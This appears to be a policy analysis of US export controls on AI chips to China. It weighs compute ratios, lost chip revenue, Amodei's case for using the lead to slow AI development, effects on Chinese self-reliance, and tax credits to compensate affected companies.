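Rhodium Group says supporters of strict controls give up revenue from China, but its ratios don't measure how much. A rough calculation shows why the amount could vary so much. Suppose American data centres hold $1 trillion of AI chips in 2027, and that equal amounts of compute cost the same everywhere. Chinese companies can use $143 billion of chips if the American lead in compute is 7 times, but only $83 billion if it is 12 times. Most of the $60 billion difference would be American chips, since China could not change its own production much by then.

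At a 75% margin, American sellers would lose $45 billion if they replaced none of the lost sales, or $4.5 billion if they replaced 90%. These are totals for all the chips in use, not yearly losses. Strict controls cost least and work best during a shortage, because American data centres can buy the chips that China cannot, which increases the American lead and spares Nvidia most of the loss. If chips are plentiful, the same ban costs more and adds nothing to American compute.

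A large lead in compute may also bring only a small lead in AI. Rhodium Group puts American compute at about 6 times China's before any tightening of the restrictions. But the law professors Bloomfield and Gordon (2026) write in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* that recent Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months. Chinese developers have made up much of the difference in other ways, for example by writing more efficient software or training on the answers of American models.

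### From a lead to slower development

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the United States to use its lead to develop AI more carefully. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, he argued that denying chips and chipmaking machines to autocracies for a few years would give democracies a buffer. They could use it to build powerful AI with more attention to the risks, under legal rules that covered all their companies. His later essays, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, call for speed limits on the most advanced development. As Rhodium Group summarises the case, the United States can accept such limits only if China slows down too.

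The argument has four premises:

1. Very advanced AI is dangerous enough to justify slower development.
2. American companies will not slow down if a Chinese developer would then overtake them.
3. Denying China compute delays its developers.
4. American companies will use the extra time to make their models safer.

Much of the disagreement about the danger concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors. Rhodium Group says models cannot yet do this without people, but may be getting close. A lead of a few months could matter enormously if the first country to reach that point gains a decisive advantage, but there is less reason to accept large losses for a short lead if the effects arrive gradually. A decisive advantage would also make slowing down harder, because each American company would have more reason to get there first.

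The delay from a ban may be shorter than the compute ratios suggest. Suppose Chinese compute triples every year. Starting from one-seventh of the American total, China would take about 21 months to reach the level the United States has today. Under strict enforcement, it would start from one-twelfth and take about 27 months, six months longer. But the same calculation puts China about 20 months behind when the American lead is sixfold, although Chinese models at that point trail by only a few months. If the true gap is five months, a quarter of the calculated one, the delay from strict enforcement might also be a quarter as long, or only six weeks.

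Chinese copying weakens the case for controls in another way. A developer that learns from American models has less to learn from when American companies slow down, so it slows down too. It may catch up, but overtaking is harder. American companies could then slow down somewhat with less risk of being overtaken, even without a larger lead in compute.

Fear of China is also only one reason companies hurry. Even if China fell a year further behind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still be racing one another. Amodei's proposal addresses this with common rules, which an export control does not create. Without such rules, companies could use a larger lead to earn more or move even faster.

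Anthropic also has a commercial interest in strict controls. It already refuses to sell to Chinese-owned companies, so it loses few customers when controls limit those companies' access to chips, and the controls weaken some of its competitors. Nvidia has the opposite interest. These interests do not make either company's arguments wrong, but they are a reason to look for evidence from other sources.

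### Self-reliance and influence

Nvidia's Jensen Huang and other opponents of tighter controls see self-improvement as another step in ordinary AI progress. According to Rhodium Group, they argue that controls speed up China's move to its own chips and waste a chance to keep China dependent on American chips. The research and new suppliers that followed earlier controls support the first claim.

The second part is weaker. Beijing has restricted purchases of Nvidia chips that Washington would allow, and Rhodium Group expects it to keep pursuing self-reliance if American policy stays muddled. Selling chips also gives the United States little leverage, because Washington cannot take them back. Renting them out gives it more, since an American cloud company can close a Chinese customer's account within minutes. A Chinese developer that understood this would rent American chips while it needed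 them and prepare to do without them.

Controls could also reduce US influence in other countries. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* raised this concern about an earlier rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips in much of the world. It warned that buyers might turn to a separate, China-led set of AI products, and noted that Malaysia was on course to have the world's third-largest data-centre industry by 2026. The government never enforced that rule, and BIS formally abolished it in November. Its replacement singles out far fewer countries, but Malaysia is one of them.

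Opponents also point to the Cold War, when Western controls delayed the Soviet bloc but did not stop it from acquiring technology. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* concludes from such evidence that controls can slow China but not stop it. Slowing China would be enough for Amodei's argument, provided the delay is long and American companies use it well.

The effects of the November rule should provide some evidence:

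| What to watch | Result that favours tighter controls | Result that favours looser controls |
|---|---|---|
| New Chinese models after February 2027 | They fall further behind American models | They keep pace using Chinese chips |
| Huawei's chip production | A lack of machines and memory holds it back | It grows faster than Huawei planned before the rule |
| Data centres in Malaysia and Brazil | They keep buying American chips | They switch to Chinese chips |
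| American AI companies | They test for longer or accept common limits | They release models as quickly as before |

The last row is the most direct test of whether a lead improves safety. Chinese models could fall behind because American companies had sped up, in which case the controls would have widened the gap without making anyone more careful.

### Repaying companies through tax credits

If the lead is worth having, the government could compensate the companies that lose sales because of the controls. Bloomfield and Gordon propose combining stricter controls with tax credits for the affected industries. They argue that companies would then have less reason to lobby against the controls and more reason to keep investing in research.

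The idea comes partly from the Cold War. In 1960 the federal government paid for 65% of American research and development, and it bought much of the most advanced technology, so companies had little wish to anger it by selling to the Soviet Union. By 2024 its share of research spending had fallen to 19%, while businesses paid for 75%. Federal purchases now make up less than 1% of sales at companies such as Micron and Qualcomm. In 2025, almost half of Qualcomm's sales went to companies with headquarters in China.

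ITIF's scenarios for the chip industry allow a rough estimate of what it would cost taxpayers to replace the lost research, a figure Bloomfield and Gordon's article doesn't give. In a 2000 review of earlier studies, the economists Bronwyn Hall and John Van Reenen concluded that a dollar of research tax credit leads to about a dollar of extra research. At that rate, replacing the lost research would cost about $0.3 billion a year if chip companies lost 10% of their Chinese revenue and barely cut research, and $13.6 billion a year if they lost all of it and cut research in proportion.

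Repaying lost profits would cost far more. At a 60% margin, the $76.7 billion of revenue lost in ITIF's full-break scenario would mean $46 billion a year in lost profit. The government would also have to work out what each company would have sold without the controls. If Nvidia had recovered 90% of its lost margin by selling to other customers and the government ignored those sales, it would pay Nvidia ten times what the company had actually lost.

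The form of the subsidy also determines whether the money restores research. In the earlier example, a company cancels a chip that costs $1 billion to design, because without China it would earn a margin of only $900 million. If the government pays the company $300 million for its lost market, the project still loses money, so the company cancels it and keeps the payment. A 15% credit on design costs reduces the company's cost to $850 million, which makes the project profitable again. The credit costs taxpayers $150 million, half as much as the payment.

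Bloomfield and Gordon answer two objections. The first is that chip factories are already full, so Chinese orders only raise prices and don't affect research. They agree this may be true in the short term, but say companies plan research around the market they expect years later. The second is that the credits would be a handout to some of the world's richest companies. They accept that this has some force, but reply that past subsidies have successfully targeted research rather than profits. Their case is strongest for projects that were barely profitable. Nvidia, which has cash to spare, would have done most of its research without any credit.

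A credit moves part of the cost from shareholders to taxpayers, but the country still loses the foreign sales. The country gains only if the extra research is worth more than it costs. A credit also doesn't win customers back from Huawei. It may not end the lobbying either, because companies would have to trust Congress to keep paying for as long as the controls last, and they would have a new reason to exaggerate their losses.

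### Credits for AI services

An ordinary tax credit only reduces a company's tax bill, so it is little help to an AI developer that is losing money, as Anthropic was in the third quarter of 2026. To help such a developer, the government would have to pay the credit in cash or let the developer sell it to a business that owes tax.

Research spending would be easier to measure than lost subscriptions. US tax law already counts some payments for renting computers towards the general research credit, and compute is a large part of an AI developer's research costs. Anthropic reported $9.7 billion of research costs for the first half of 2026. At that rate, a 10% credit would be worth about $1.9 billion a year, more than the $1.2 billion in margin Anthropic might lose if a government ban removed its remaining China-linked customers.

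Deciding which companies qualify for a credit would be awkward. Anthropic chose to stop serving Chinese-owned customers in 2025. If the government covered only losses caused by its own rules, Anthropic would get nothing, while a competitor that served the same customers until a ban would get a credit. Companies would then have a reason to keep risky customers until a ban took effect. Paying for voluntary refusals would avoid this, but a company could then claim a credit for leaving a market where it was already failing.

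A research credit could also work against the purpose of the controls. If the government restricts China's compute so that American companies can slow down, and then pays those companies to do more research, much of the money will go to building the next model sooner. The government could limit the credit to safety research, but it would have to define safety research more precisely than the companies do now.
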